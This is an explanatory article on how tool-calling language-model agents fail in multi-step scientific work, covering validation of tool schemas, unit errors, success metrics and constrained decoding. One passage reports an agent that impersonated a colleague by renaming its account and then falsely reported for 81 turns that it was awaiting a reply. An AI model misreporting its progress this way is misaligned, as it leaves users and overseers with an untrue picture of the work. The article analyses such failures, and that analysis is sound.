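# Why language-model agents fail in multi-step scientific procedures: tool schemas, the cost of tool calls and the decision to move on

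## How an agent carries out a procedure by calling tools

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it can call tools and see their results. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text; it cannot start a simulation, query a database or operate an instrument. A tool is an external program, database or instrument that the agent can use by sending it a structured request. This request, known as a tool call, consists of the tool's name and its arguments. Ordinary software called the scaffold (many authors write "harness") connects the model to the tools. It writes the prompts, runs the calls, keeps the history and ends the run. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of failed runs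 by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), defines an agent in the same way. A success rate therefore describes the model and scaffold together, and the same model may do better or worse in another scaffold.

Much scientific computing already suits such a loop. A chemistry calculation or an analysis of sequencing data is often a chain of programs, each using the output of the one before, with a person reading the output between steps and deciding whether to go on. An agent takes over from that person, running the programs and making those decisions.

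### One turn of the loop

At the start of a turn, the scaffold sends the model its instructions, the user's task, a definition of every available tool and a record of the run so far. A tool definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the fields, types and permitted values of a call in machine-readable form. The model retains no information between requests, so in OpenAI's *function calling* guide the application sends back the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the call's output together.

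The model then writes either an ordinary message or one or more tool calls. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which each call has an identifier, the name of the tool and an object holding the arguments. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The scaffold reads the name and arguments, runs the program and sends back the output under the same identifier, so the model can match results to requests when it has made several at once.

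The result a tool returns is called the observation. It is usually a string, which may hold structured data, an error code or plain text, and the model has to interpret it. The model receives only the tool's schema and this result, not the code behind them. If a simulation program writes a warning to a log file and the tool returns only the final energy, the agent cannot detect the warning unless it can open the log with another call.

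Some tools, such as web search and code execution, run on the model provider's own servers. For these, the provider runs an inner loop that can go through several searches before returning anything to the application. OpenAI also offers a variant, described in its *programmatic tool calling* guide, in which the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls the tools and uses the fields they return.

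The run ends when the scaffold detects a stop signal, which is whatever it is programmed to treat as the end of the task. In Anthropic's interface, every response includes a stop reason, and the scaffold continues the loop only while that reason is "tool_use". Other values can mean that the model finished its reply, hit the output length limit, reached a preset stop sequence or refused. A scaffold that doesn't distinguish these cases can mistake a truncated reply for an answer. Even a normal ending means only that the model wrote a message without a tool call, because the basic loop doesn't check the work.

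Most scaffolds also limit the number of turns. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process compactly for agents that experiment in a simulated physical world. At turn t, the model receives the task and the history h(t) = (a₀, o₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where each a is a tool call and each o is the observation that followed. The model picks the next call, and the environment returns the next observation. An episode ends when the agent takes a designated final action, a simulation succeeds, or the agent uses its last permitted turn.

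### From ReAct's text format to native function calling

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Earlier systems had prompted models either to reason in text or to pick actions. In ReAct, the model alternates between the two. It writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation and then writes another thought. Formally, ReAct adds all of language to the set of actions the model can take. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it stays in the context and can influence what the model does next.

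All of this was plain text. The model, PaLM-540B, had no special training for the format, so the researchers included a few complete handwritten runs in the prompt. They used six for a set of questions that each required more than one Wikipedia page. The model could write "search" or "lookup" with a term in brackets, or "finish" with an answer, which ended the run. If the model gave no answer within seven steps (five on a fact-checking task), the run counted as having failed to return one. Thoughts helped in a text-based household game, where the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of tasks and the best prompt with actions alone solved 45%. On the Wikipedia questions, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% of a model that reasoned without any tools. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failed runs and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thought and action,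 and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) later reported that the success rates of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus in the household game fell to single digits when both examples in the prompt came from a different type of task. Current models do not depend on examples in this way, because their developers train them to call tools. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the prompt in a syntax it has trained the model on, and warns that adding examples may make reasoning models perform worse. In the 2026 experiments of Chandra and colleagues, the ReAct baseline gives models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a task description and tools, but no solved examples.

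In native function calling, the call arrives as a separate structured object, so the scaffold no longer has to extract an action from a paragraph. In an intermediate stage, developers described the functions inside the prompt text. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* page marks that format as out of date and recommends the structured one as more reliable. Reasoning models still reason between calls, and OpenAI requires the application to pass the reasoning items back along with the tool outputs. "ReAct" today therefore usually refers to the loop of reasoning and tool calls, whatever format the calls take.

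### A constructed example: the energy of a reaction

Suppose a chemist asks an agent for the reaction energy of ethylene and hydrogen combining to form ethane. The case and its tools are invented, but the procedure is a standard one:

1. Build a starting structure for each of the three molecules.
2. Optimise each geometry, that is, move the atoms until the forces on them almost vanish.
3. Confirm that each optimisation has converged.
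4. Compute the energy of each optimised structure with the same method.
5. Subtract the energies of the reactants from that of the product, and report the difference with its units.

At the second step the agent sends this call for ethane:

```json
{
  "name": "optimise_geometry",
  "input": {
    "structure": "ethane_start.xyz",
    "method": "B3LYP/6-31G*",
    "force_threshold": 0.01,
    "max_steps": 50
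  }
}
```

The tool returns `{"status": "finished", "converged": false}`. Both fields are correct. The program finished without crashing, but it stopped because it had used all 50 steps, and the largest remaining force was still above the threshold.

To get this far, the agent had to make a valid call, which means naming an existing tool and giving each argument the right type and a permitted value. A force threshold of "tight" would fail where the schema requires a number. Validity doesn't ensure that the call is correct, though. The call would still have been valid if the agent had passed the file for ethylene by mistake.

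The agent now faces a step decision. It can advance, repeat or repair the step, check further, or stop. Advancing would be a mistake that is easy to overlook, because the energy program will accept the unconverged structure and return a number, and the subtraction will give a normal-looking answer in kilojoules per mole. A sound decision is to resume the optimisation from the last geometry, or first to find out why it stalled.

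Raising the limit from 50 steps to 500 may let the calculation converge, but that call could take up to ten times as much computing time. Loosening the threshold takes less computing time but changes what "converged" means. For the hydrogen molecule, which has only one bond length to adjust, a second check after a converged result adds very little information. Each further call also lengthens the history that the model has to process on every later turn.

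An agent can meet one of these demands and fail another. It might write every call correctly but report an energy from the unconverged ethane. Or it might notice the "false" but keep resending the call with the same starting file and the same 50 steps until it runs out of turns.

Wang and colleagues describe a real run that is close to the second case. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The software had renamed the account and sent the message, but the agent never checked whether the message had reached the right person.

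### Measuring success over repeated runs

A model samples its text with some randomness, so the same agent can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. Researchers account for this with two measures, which can differ widely for the same agent. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k is s^k. A benchmark averages these values over its tasks.

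Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k and gave estimators for both. If an agent attempts a task m times and succeeds c times, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)  and  pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k).

If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and k = 3, then 35 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes and one contains only failures. Pass^3 is therefore about 29% and pass@3 about 99%.

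The relevant figure depends on whether there is a way to tell a good run from a bad one. Programmers often have unit tests, so several attempts are useful to them if one passes. The chemist in the example has no such test for the reaction energy, so three runs that return three different values do not help much, even if one is right. For an agent whose results go straight into further work, pass^k is the more appropriate measure.

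Pass^k also helps show how failures are distributed across tasks. In June 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single try and about 25% at pass^8. If every task had had the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Newer data show similar clustering. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated runs published by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In 83% of the sets of runs, all runs succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Requiring consistency still reduces the length of task agents can manage. By another calculation that Zhao reports, the task length at which agents have an even chance of success is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when they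 must succeed four times out of four than when they must succeed once.

### How errors add up over the steps

There is a simple model of why long procedures fail. If a procedure has n steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

success = p^n.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of completing five steps and about a 60% chance of completing ten. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to task length, measured by the time a human needs. If the risk of failure per minute of human work is constant, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third that long.

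The model is a useful first approximation, mainly because it shows how quickly small error rates become large ones, but it should not be taken as a forecast. The value of n depends on whether we count steps or calls. Calculating the reaction energy takes five steps, but with three molecules it needs at least nine calls if each call handles one molecule. At a 95% success rate, using nine calls instead of five steps lowers the estimate from 77% to 63%. Failures also add steps. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

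A more basic difficulty is that errors are correlated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes two steps, each of which succeeds half of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/4. But if both steps succeed exactly when the same coin lands heads, the chance that both succeed is 1/2, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. Multiplication is exact only when each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, and there is no reason for that probability to stay constant through a procedure.

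An agent's failures at different steps are probably positively correlated more often than not. An agent that takes "finished" to mean "converged" for ethane will tend to do the same for ethylene. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, from collections published in 2025, and in 74 of them the agents kept a wrong belief or other faulty state and used it again later. When failures are concentrated in some runs, other runs have none, so the overall success rate can exceed the product of the average success rates of the steps, as *Grounded Scaling* (2026) also observes.

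Differences between tasks have a similar effect, and they can mislead anyone who estimates the risk per step from a success curve. Suppose half of all procedures are easy, with a 99% chance of success per step, and half are hard, with an 80% chance. The average success rate is 51% over ten steps and 41% over twenty, so 82% of the runs that survive the first ten steps also survive the next ten. The agent appears to become more reliable because most runs of the hard procedures have already failed, but its error rate within each procedure never changes. Ord has since given up the constant-risk model and concluded that the risk declines as a task proceeds. Zhao proves that the usual success curves cannot establish this, since mixtures like the one above can produce the same curves. Repeated runs of the same tasks provide more information, and in one release of METR's data they suggest that the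 risk rises for five frontier models. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with these data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer.

Another limitation of the simple model is that every failed step counts as a failed run, although agents repair some of their errors. *My FAULT* (2026) records an agent in a household simulation whose task was to put a hot tomato on a side table. Three attempts to heat the tomato did nothing, and the agent later assumed that it was hot. At step 15 the agent examined the tomato, found it cold and heated it properly. It completed the task in 19 steps, compared with eight in a run without errors. If an agent could notice every failure and had two independent attempts at each step, a 95% success rate per step would rise to 99.75%, and a ten-step procedure would succeed about 98% of the time. Whether agents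 notice their failures and whether a second attempt is independent of the first are separate empirical questions.

Some errors do not affect the answer. Near a molecule's optimal geometry, its energy changes only with the square of the remaining displacement, so the energy from the unconverged ethane run may be correct to every digit the chemist needs. But if the optimiser stopped while the two ends of the molecule were still rotating into place, the energy could be too high by up to about 12 kilojoules per mole. The output would contain `converged: false` in both cases.

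## What a tool schema catches and what it lets through

Before running a tool call, the scaffold can check it against the tool's schema. The check is deterministic and takes almost no compute, but it catches only errors in the form of the call, so its value depends on how common those errors are. Most of the mistakes current models make in scientific work seem to be of other kinds.

### Checking a call after the model has written it

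Most providers describe tools in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for structured data. The geometry tool from the reaction-energy example could have this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "optimise_geometry",
  "description": "Relax a structure until the largest force is below the threshold.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "structure": { "type": "string" },
      "method": { "type": "string", "enum": ["B3LYP/6-31G*", "PBE/6-31G*"] },
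      "force_threshold": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 0.1 },
      "max_steps": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500, "default": 50 }
    },
    "required": ["structure", "method", "force_threshold"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

As Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* explains, `properties` lists the fields with their types, `required` names the fields that must appear, and setting `additionalProperties` to false rules out any others. The keyword `enum` lists permitted values. Once the model has written a call, the scaffold can validate it as follows:

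1. Parse the arguments as JSON. A missing bracket ends the check here.
2. Look up the tool's name in the list of available tools.
3. Compare the field names. All three required fields must be present, and no undeclared one.
4. Compare the types. A `max_steps` of "50" in quotation marks is a string and fails, because the schema asks for an integer.
5. Compare the values with the permitted values and ranges. "B3LYP" alone fails because it isn't in the list, and 5,000 steps exceed the maximum.

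The scaffold runs the tool only if the call matches the schema. Otherwise it returns an error in place of the tool's output, and no computing time is lost. The error can be just "invalid tool call", or it can name the field, the expected type and the permitted values. Some providers can also enforce the schema while the model writes the call, by blocking invalid text, as Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes.

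### Interface, execution and semantic errors

An agent that leaves out `method` makes an interface error, which is a call that violates the schema. The validator catches every such error.

If the agent asks for "ethane_strat.xyz" when the file is called "ethane_start.xyz", the call passes because the schema requires only a string, but the program cannot find the file. A call that fits the schema but fails when it runs is an execution error. The tool's designer partly determines which mistakes the schema catches and which become execution errors. A scaffold that listed the existing files as the permitted values of `structure`, and updated the list at every turn, would reject the misspelt name before running anything.

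A semantic error is a call that fits the schema and may run, but is wrong or useless for the task. Suppose the agent computes the energies of ethylene and hydrogen with B3LYP and that of ethane with PBE. All three calls are valid and return a number. But total energies from different methods are not comparable, so subtracting them gives a meaningless reaction energy. Checking each call separately cannot catch this error, because it comes from using different methods across calls.

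When an agent confuses one tool with another, the error may be in the form of the call or only in its meaning. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes calls that name one tool but carry the arguments of another. The validator rejects such a call only if the arguments violate the named tool's schema. If the energy tool and another tool take the same two fields, a structure and a method, the validator can't detect that the agent called the energy tool by mistake.

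### A threshold in the wrong unit

Suppose the agent wants to stop when the largest force falls below 0.05 eV/Å, a common choice in materials science, but the program reads the threshold in hartree/bohr, the atomic units of many quantum chemistry codes. One hartree is 27.211 eV and one bohr is 0.5292 Å, so

1 hartree/bohr = 27.211 / 0.5292 eV/Å ≈ 51.4 eV/Å.

The program therefore stops once the largest force is below 0.05 × 51.4 ≈ 2.6 eV/Å, a threshold 51 times as loose as the agent intended. The call passes validation because 0.05 is a positive number no greater than 0.1.

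Treating the carbon–carbon bond in ethane as a spring with a stiffness k of about 28 eV/Å² gives an estimate of the effect on the answer. At a remaining force F, the bond is F/k from its equilibrium length and the energy is F²/2k too high. With the misread threshold, the bond can be off by 0.09 Å and the energy by about 11 kJ/mol, roughly 8% of the reaction energy. With the intended threshold, the energy error from this bond would be about 0.004 kJ/mol. The agent got a warning when the optimiser ran out of steps, but here it gets none because the tool reports `converged: true`.

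Lowering the range's maximum to 0.005 hartree/bohr would catch this mistake, because the tool would reject 0.05, and hardly anyone needs a higher threshold. But an agent that wanted a strict 0.001 eV/Å and entered 0.001 would still pass the check and get a threshold of 0.051 eV/Å. A range catches a unit error only when the number entered is implausible in the unit the tool expects.

Such mistakes are common. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of simulations built with the help of language models, describes a run in which the model used 12 kg/mol for the molar mass of carbon instead of 0.012, which made a reaction term wrong by a factor of about 1,000. In another run, the model set the speed of a gas at an inlet to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s, and nobody noticed for thirteen prompts. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) tested agents on designing spacecraft trajectories and found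 that mixed-up units and reference frames were the most pervasive source of error. When a solver failed because it had received distances in astronomical units instead of kilometres, the model often tried a wider launch window instead of correcting the units.

### Prose documentation against schemas: a controlled study

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested whether the form of a tool's documentation affects how an agent uses it. The agent had to diagnose faults in simulated software systems by searching logs, reading files, querying metrics and running tests. It received the documentation in one of three forms: prose, a JSON Schema, or the same schema with structured diagnostics that pointed to the faulty field after an invalid call. A schema usually contains more detail than a prose description, which would confound the comparison, so Sigdel and Baral generated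 both from one master specification with the same fields, limits and examples.

They ran eight tasks with budgets of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps and three random seeds, and scored 276 runs after excluding 12 that timed out. They also listed the acceptable sequences of calls for each task, and counted a valid call that fitted none of them as a semantic error.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with diagnostics |
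|---|---|---|---|
| Interface errors | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Execution errors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic errors | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schema reduced interface errors by about a third, but semantic errors tripled. Part of that increase comes from how errors are counted, since only a valid call can count as a semantic error. Interface and semantic errors together averaged 6.3 per run with prose and 6.75 with a schema, so the agent made about as many bad calls as before, but more of them were well-formed. The structured diagnostics did not change the averages.

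The study tested only a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The model completed no task under any condition, so the experiment cannot show whether fewer interface errors lead to more completed tasks. Sigdel and Baral call it a pilot. Its design is more useful than its numbers, and it would be worth repeating with a capable model.

### How often current models write invalid or wrong calls

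Counts of how many wrong calls pass validation are scarce for recent models, and the best ones come from everyday functions instead of scientific tools. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, slightly altered tool definitions. On one benchmark the model got 85 of 300 calls wrong, and 22 of the 85 passed validation. On another it got 84 of 200 wrong, and 11 of the 84 passed. A validator would therefore catch about 74% of the wrong calls on the first benchmark and 87% on the second.

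In scientific simulation, by contrast, code often runs or passes a syntax check but is still wrong. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) asked models to build simulations of mechanical systems. Averaged over the eight best open-weight models, 9.9% of tasks produced no simulation that ran, and another 17.1% produced one that ran but was physically wrong. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), Park, Chung and colleagues had agents based on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 write scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program. The agents could run LAMMPS's own syntax check before submitting, and every script they submitted was syntactically correct, but many were still wrong. In one task, 99% of the simplest agent's scripts failed because they misused the same option.

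Other tests had similar results. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed the failures of agents that used a geochemistry simulator. Many of Claude Opus 4.6's failures came from input files that ran without error messages but contained a modelling flaw, such as a missing keyword for balancing electric charge. *MDGYM* (2026) traced errors in molecular simulations by Claude Code and Codex to inconsistencies between the structure, the forces and the simulation protocol, rather than to wrong syntax. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) reports a LAMMPS script by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that passed every automated check but failed human review on physical grounds.

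Newer models still make formal mistakes. In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026) had seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 4 Argon, calibrate a simulation of sand against laboratory data in three sessions each. In seven of the 21 sessions, the agent passed an argument of the wrong type or used a name that didn't exist. In eight, going by the published list of mistakes, it wrote code that ran but was physically wrong: stresses in pascals under a heading for kilopascals, reversed signs, or walls that didn't move or failed to hold the pressure. The agents found most of these mistakes themselves, and 20 sessions reached their targets.

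In most of these studies the model writes a script or an input file and passes it on as text, so a schema can check only that it is a string. Mistakes such as a misspelt command are left to the simulator's own parser and appear as execution errors. A server for the engineering program PLAXIS 3D, which Han and colleagues mention, instead offers 19 tools with typed arguments. This allows a schema to check more of each call, but limits the agent to the operations those tools support.

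A single wrong value in a valid call can lead to a wrong final answer. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted the first call of a run after the model had written it and replaced one argument with another valid value: Manchester for London, a different patient, or a date shifted by 180 days. The agent then continued from the result of the altered call. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among runs in which the altered call executed without errors, the rise was 44.7 percentage points. The seven models were older, such as GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, and the tools were simulated calendars, weather services, shops and medical records. Current models might more often detect a mismatched result, such as weather for the wrong city.

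### Why schemas are brittle

Even the formal protection depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as nesting. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, warns that a model may flatten nested fields, writing an inner field one level too high. The model may get the structure right several times in a row and then fail. Suppose `force_threshold` belonged inside an optional group called `convergence`, but the agent wrote it outside. The validator would reject the call if the schema set `additionalProperties` to false. Otherwise the call would pass, and a program that ignores unknown fields would run with its own default threshold.

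Providers also treat the same schema differently. OpenAI's strict mode, which holds the model to the schema, requires every field and does not accept default values, according to LangChain. The optional `max_steps` would have to become a required field that may be null, and the tool would need extra code to turn null into 50. Anthropic supports only part of JSON Schema, and its *Structured outputs* explains that most of its helper functions move unsupported limits such as `minimum` and `maximum` into the field's description. The limit of 500 steps then becomes advice to the model, and a call for 5,000 steps gets through unless something checks it against the original schema. *Provider quirks*, from the documentation of the conversion library toolschema, lists similar rewrites for each provider. voicerun's *JSON Schema Support* advises developers who want portable schemas to avoid numeric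 limits and text patterns, but scientific tools need those keywords most.

Tools also change. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard through which servers list their tools for agents. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 such servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Twelve models then solved the same tasks with the original and altered tools, and a language model graded the results. With the altered tools, GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. The agents received the new definitions, so syntax violations in their calls hardly increased, but planning and reasoning errors rose by about 35%. In one case, a train-ticket tool's new description mentioned that station codes were available from another tool. The agent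 then searched for trains between two particular stations instead of between the two cities, and so failed to find some of them.

The drop may partly reflect how well the tasks suited the tools. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored about 12% lower on older, real versions of the servers than on the current ones. This suggests that agents do worse on any version other than the one used to create the tasks.

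Renaming a field seems to matter little if the model sees the new name. In tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, schema changes such as renamed fields lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 0.7 percentage points and outdated examples in the descriptions lowered it by 1.3, but adding one similar tool lowered it by 4.7. A validator with the current schema will also reject an old field name, but it cannot detect when a field keeps its name and changes its meaning, for instance if a new release of the geometry program switched its threshold from eV/Å to hartree/bohr.

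Vague or misleading tool descriptions cause errors of both form and meaning. Gurram's agents received descriptions of the tools without schemas, and some guessed field names, writing "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". A more serious error, involving a LAMMPS option, spoilt 99% of scripts in the study by Park and colleagues. The agent was asked to measure how far lithium ions travel in a liquid and to remove the overall drift of the system. It used the `com` (centre of mass) option, which subtracts the drift of the selected ions instead of that of the whole system. When a second model marked the relevant passages in the manual, the pass rate rose from 1% to 66%.

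A wrong scientific identifier is usually as well-formed as the right one, so a pattern in the schema will usually accept it. For example, in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text, ethane is `CC` and ethylene is `C=C`, and both are valid. In the Ensembl database, the human genes BRCA1 (ENSG00000012048) and BRCA2 (ENSG00000139618) have identifiers in the same format.

The model may not detect the mismatch either. In *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) gave language models a SMILES string and a drug name and asked whether the two referred to the same molecule. When the name belonged to a different but structurally similar drug, the models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the pairs. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters and came from older families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, so larger current models may do better.

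### What richer types could catch

JSON has types for numbers and strings but not for forces, molecules or trajectories. A tool can make up for some of this by requiring more information than it strictly needs. If `force_threshold` were an object with a value and a unit, the agent would write 0.05 and "eV/angstrom", and the program could convert the value or reject it. Han and colleagues describe GeoMCP, a geotechnical server that stores each calculation method with its equations, units and limits of applicability.

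Molecules allow a similar check. A chemistry library can parse a SMILES string and reject one that gives an atom too many bonds. The tool could also require the molecular formula, to catch a molecule that is valid but wrong. An agent that sent the ethylene file with the formula C₂H₆ would get an error, because the file contains only four hydrogen atoms. The formula doesn't distinguish isomers, such as ethanol and dimethyl ether, so a database lookup that compares the name with the structure would be stricter. Some identifiers include a check digit, which exposes most typing errors but not a confusion between two molecules, because the registry numbers of both, such as 74-84-0 for ethane and 74-85-1 for ethylene, have correct check digits.

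Errors can arise when one program's output file becomes another's input. A trajectory file may record the true positions of atoms or positions folded back into the simulation box, and a diffusion rate computed from folded positions is wrong. Park and colleagues had their agents store results in a structured file together with the conventions needed to read them. Before this change, an agent sometimes misread a log file and picked the wrong starting frame for the main simulation. After the change, such hand-off errors disappeared from that stage.

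A language model can also judge the arguments. In *Gecko* (2026), after the ordinary type check, a model judges whether each value has the described format and lies in a reasonable range. It receives the call and the schema but not the task, and is told to accept a call when in doubt, so it could object to an interest rate of 40 but not to the wrong molecule. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) addresses simulation inputs that put a permitted value in the wrong region of the simulation model. It recommends moving construction, calculation and checking from the language model into ordinary code where possible.

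A richer type catches a mistake only if the mistake changes something the type records. The two programs Han and colleagues used to simulate sand both have a parameter for rolling friction, but they define it differently. For grains of equal size, a value of 0.7 in one corresponds to 0.35 in the other. Both values have no units and lie between 0 and 1, so checking units or ranges would not reveal that an agent had copied the value from one program to the other without converting it.

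## Forcing valid output while the model writes

A validator rejects a malformed tool call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls by blocking every token that would break the schema while the model writes. (Tokens are the pieces of text, such as words, parts of words and brackets, that a language model produces one at a time.) Any call the model completes is then well-formed. Researchers disagree about whether the blocking makes the call's contents worse, and much of the disagreement arises because they used different grammars, the rules that determine which tokens are allowed. Some grammars blocked only broken syntax, while others also blocked the model's intermediate reasoning or the action that the task required.

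### How a schema blocks tokens

Before the model starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar or an automaton, which is a set of states with a list of what may come next in each. After `"max_steps": `, for example, a digit may follow but a quotation mark may not. The same four steps then repeat for every token:

1. The model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
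2. The software looks up which tokens the current state permits and sets the probability of all others to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. It picks a token from the new distribution and moves the automaton to the next state.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

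q(v) = p(v) / Z for every v in A, and 0 for all others, where Z = Σ p(u) over all u in A.

Suppose the agent from the reaction-energy example has written `"method": "` and only three next tokens have any noticeable probability. Two are B3LYP/6-31G* and PBE/6-31G*, which the schema permits. The third is M06-2X, a common method that this tool doesn't offer.

| Next token | Likely continuation | Model's probability | After masking |
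|---|---|---|---|
| `B` | B3LYP/6-31G* | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| `P` | PBE/6-31G* | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| `M` | M06-2X/6-31G* | 0.60 | 0 |

Here Z = 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and dividing by it keeps `B` three times as likely as `P`. Without the constraint, the model would most likely have written M06-2X. A validator would then have returned an error, perhaps listing the two permitted methods, and the agent could have changed its plan. Constrained decoding produces no error, and the agent will probably run the calculation with B3LYP.

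Z is the total probability that the model gives to valid tokens, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the "feasible mass". *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives how far the mask moves the model's distribution. Among all distributions that use only permitted tokens, q is the closest to p by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the divergence equals −ln Z. In the example it is 0.92. If the model had given 99% of its probability to valid tokens, it would be 0.01. These divergences add up over the tokens of a call, so masking changes little when the model was going to follow the schema anyway and a lot when the mask repeatedly overrides the model.

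The filter also checks only one token at a time. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of writing B3LYP/6-31G* and a 60% chance of starting with "PBE". After "PBE", it nearly always continues to PBE0, a different method that isn't on the list, and writes plain PBE only 5% of the time. The filter allows both beginnings because both are valid. Once the model has written "PBE", the filter blocks the "0" and the call comes out as PBE/6-31G*. The agent then uses PBE in 60% of calls, although the model would have chosen it in only 3% without the filter. Discarding all invalid calls and keeping the rest would have given B3LYP 93% of the time (0.40 / 0.43). *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that sampling exactly from the distribution of valid calls is intractable, though several methods approximate it.

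### Masking with the prompt held equal

The dispute goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which compared JSON modes, formatting instructions in the prompt, and free-form answers converted to the required format in a second step. Models did worse when they had to reason inside JSON than when they reasoned freely. But a request for JSON usually changes both the prompt, which specifies the format, and the decoding, which may enforce it.

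*The Format Tax* separates the effect of the formatting instruction from that of the mask by running the same prompt with and without the mask. On problems in mathematics, science and logic, the instruction lowered the scores of six open-weight models by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the instruction alone. Letting the model reason first and format afterwards recovered most of the loss.

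Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that masking cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning, and the right answer Y* consists of T tokens, all of which the grammar permits. Without the mask, the probability of Y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The mask divides each factor by Zₜ, the feasible mass at that step, so

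P_masked(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*),

because no Z is greater than one. If the mask removes any probability along the way, the right answer becomes strictly more likely. In the PBE0 example, B3LYP keeps its 40% and PBE rises from 3% to 60%, so neither valid answer loses. The conclusion also holds if the software always picks the most probable token, since removing the competitors of a token that already ranks first leaves it first.

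Their experiments used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and the same free reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B answered 89.6% correctly in unconstrained JSON and 91.6% when a grammar enforced the format and the number of letters. When the model had to put its reasoning into a JSON field, it averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The grammar was also active then, so comparing this result with free reasoning would have made the grammar look harmful.

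Most of the gains came from constraints that carried information about the answer, such as its exact length, and the largest gain was 17.4%. Constraints that enforced only the format helped less because the models already mostly followed it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a grammar for valid molecular structures could help in chemistry in the same way, but they did not test one.

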